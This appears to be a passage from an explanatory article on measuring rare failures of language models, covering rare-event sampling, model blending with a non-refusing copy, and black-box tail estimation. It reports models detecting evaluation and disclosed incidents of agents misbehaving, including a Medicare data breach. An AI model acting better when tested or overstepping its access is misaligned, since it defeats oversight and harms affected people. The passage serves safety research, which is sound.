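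Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, used a technique from statistical physics that does not need an unsafe copy. They studied how often a tiny model trained on children's stories writes something very hard to read. Their program repeatedly cut a story at a random point, had the model write a new ending, and tended to keep the versions that were harder to read. It then corrected the estimated probabilities for this preference. According to the paper's lay summary, 8 million stories were enough to study outputs that occur about once in a hundred trillion. Many of the hardest texts repeated one syllable over and over, which shows that rare-event sampling can also reveal what a failure looks like.

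The work took about a billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which Google's models process within seconds. But readability suits this method because it changes gradually, so the program can measure whether a story is getting closer to the target. Many harmful answers have no such scale. For example, a model either reveals a secret or does not, so researchers would first need to find a way to measure how close it came to revealing it.

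Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, also used a less safe copy and report a larger saving than Angell and colleagues. They blended Qwen 3 4B, a small model from Alibaba, with a copy that no longer refuses harmful requests, and measured how often several blends complied. The logarithm of this rate fell roughly in a straight line as the share of the original model increased, so they could extend the line to estimate the rate for the original model.

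The test used requests that the original model had refused 100 times in a row. The method had to identify which of them the model would answer at least once in 100,000 tries, and it matched plain sampling while using up to 30 times fewer sampled answers. This shows that the method can rank requests by danger, but not how accurate its estimated rates are. Pernice and Aranguri acknowledge that the straight line is only an observation and may not hold for other models or behaviours.

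*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that does not need a second model. It samples more continuations of partly written answers that seem to be heading towards a failure, much as the climate algorithm copies the hottest summers. The method identifies these answers from the model's internal activity, so an outsider cannot use it on a model available only through a company's website.

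*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that outsiders can use, because it needs only prompts and answers. The researchers applied it to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, using as few as 200 queries for an estimate. The only failure they studied in these two models was an excessively long answer. A program generated the prompts, and the researchers warn that their probabilities do not estimate how often the failure happens in real use.

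ARC hopes eventually to estimate failure rates from a model's weights, without running the model. In ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, this worked for simple networks with random weights. It sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling while using less than a hundredth of the computation, and sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than sampling could detect, with an error of less than 30%. But useful networks are trained, so their weights are not random. ARC's *AlgZoo* describes a trained network with just 432 parameters and says that even matching sampling on it would be a major breakthrough.

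### How AI systems differ from natural hazards

A climate model's errors remain however many times scientists run it. AI developers avoid this problem because they can test the same system people will use. However, they have to simulate users' requests, and the test set may not resemble what users will ask.

Users also adapt, unlike storms. Suppose a harmful request works once in a million tries, until someone finds a wording that works 20% of the time and posts it online. If 10,000 people then try it, the model will give about 2,000 harmful answers, compared with almost none at the earlier rate. Jones and colleagues assumed that test queries and real queries come from the same source, and did not test what happens when this changes.

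AI systems also change quickly. Jones and colleagues published forecasts for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in February 2025, and by September 2026 Eshra and colleagues were testing Claude Sonnet 4.6. A river's flood record may stay useful for decades, but companies often replace a model within months, and a failure rate measured on one version may not apply to the next. However, a developer can repeat the measurement on a new version within days, much faster than a hydrologist can extend a flood record.

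A model may also detect that it is being tested. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of detecting when it was being evaluated. If a model behaves better in tests than in real use, more test queries will make the estimated failure rate more precise but won't correct this bias. ARC's work on estimating probabilities from a model's weights is partly meant to avoid this problem.

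Records of real failures could help, but they depend on how closely people look and whether they report what they find. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (Fortune, October 2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by 16 October, most of them from May or June. The agents may have behaved worse in those months, or staff may have examined that period more closely. Reports can also arrive late. According to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026), an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, but nobody told the government until September.

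Calculating a rate from 19 cases would require knowing how many tasks the agents carried out and what share of them anyone checked. A company with good monitoring may report more incidents than one that rarely looks. The reports are still valuable as records of near misses, because they show which safeguards failed and which held.

### Could AI systems show signs of lost stability?

The studies of rare outputs do not use critical slowing down, and a language model has no obvious process that would slow down. A released model normally keeps the same weights and usually handles each conversation independently. A disturbance in one conversation therefore does not affect the next, so there is no recovery time to measure.

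A model in training changes gradually, as does an agent that works for days and keeps a memory of what it has done. Either might recover more slowly from small disturbances before its behaviour changed abruptly. To test this, researchers could run many copies, push some towards a failure and leave the others alone, as ecologists did with lakes. They would need to choose the indicators in advance and count the false alarms. The experiment would be much easier to repeat than the lake experiments, because a developer can start hundreds of copies from the same state.

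Jones and colleagues suggest a simpler way to monitor a model in use. A developer would track the highest failure probability among recent queries and extrapolate the trend to estimate how much longer the model could run at low risk. An upward shift would show that users were sending more dangerous queries, not that the model itself was becoming unstable.

### A catastrophe without a base rate

All the methods for rare outputs deal with failures that someone can recognize and count. They suit failures that recur across many conversations, such as harmful instructions and leaked passwords. A developer can estimate how often these failures happen, change the model and check whether the rate has fallen.

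These methods are much less useful for a single catastrophe of a kind that has never happened. Suppose a model answers a billion queries a day, or 365 billion a year, and one bad answer could start a disaster. To keep the yearly chance of such an answer below 1%, the chance per query must be below about 1 in 36 trillion. Showing this with tests alone would take about 110 trillion queries without a failure, by the 3/n rule. Importance sampling could greatly reduce that number, but only if researchers knew what the dangerous answer looked like and could make a copy of the model produce it.

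A catastrophe might also result from many actions by an agent over several weeks, each harmless by itself, along with mistakes by the people who were supposed to stop it, rather than from a single answer. Researchers could build a fault tree for such a scenario, but shared causes and overlooked paths could make the estimate far too low, as they can for a reactor. There is also no record of similar disasters to check the estimate against. Even a precise measurement of the rate of harmful answers is therefore not an estimate of the chance of a catastrophe.
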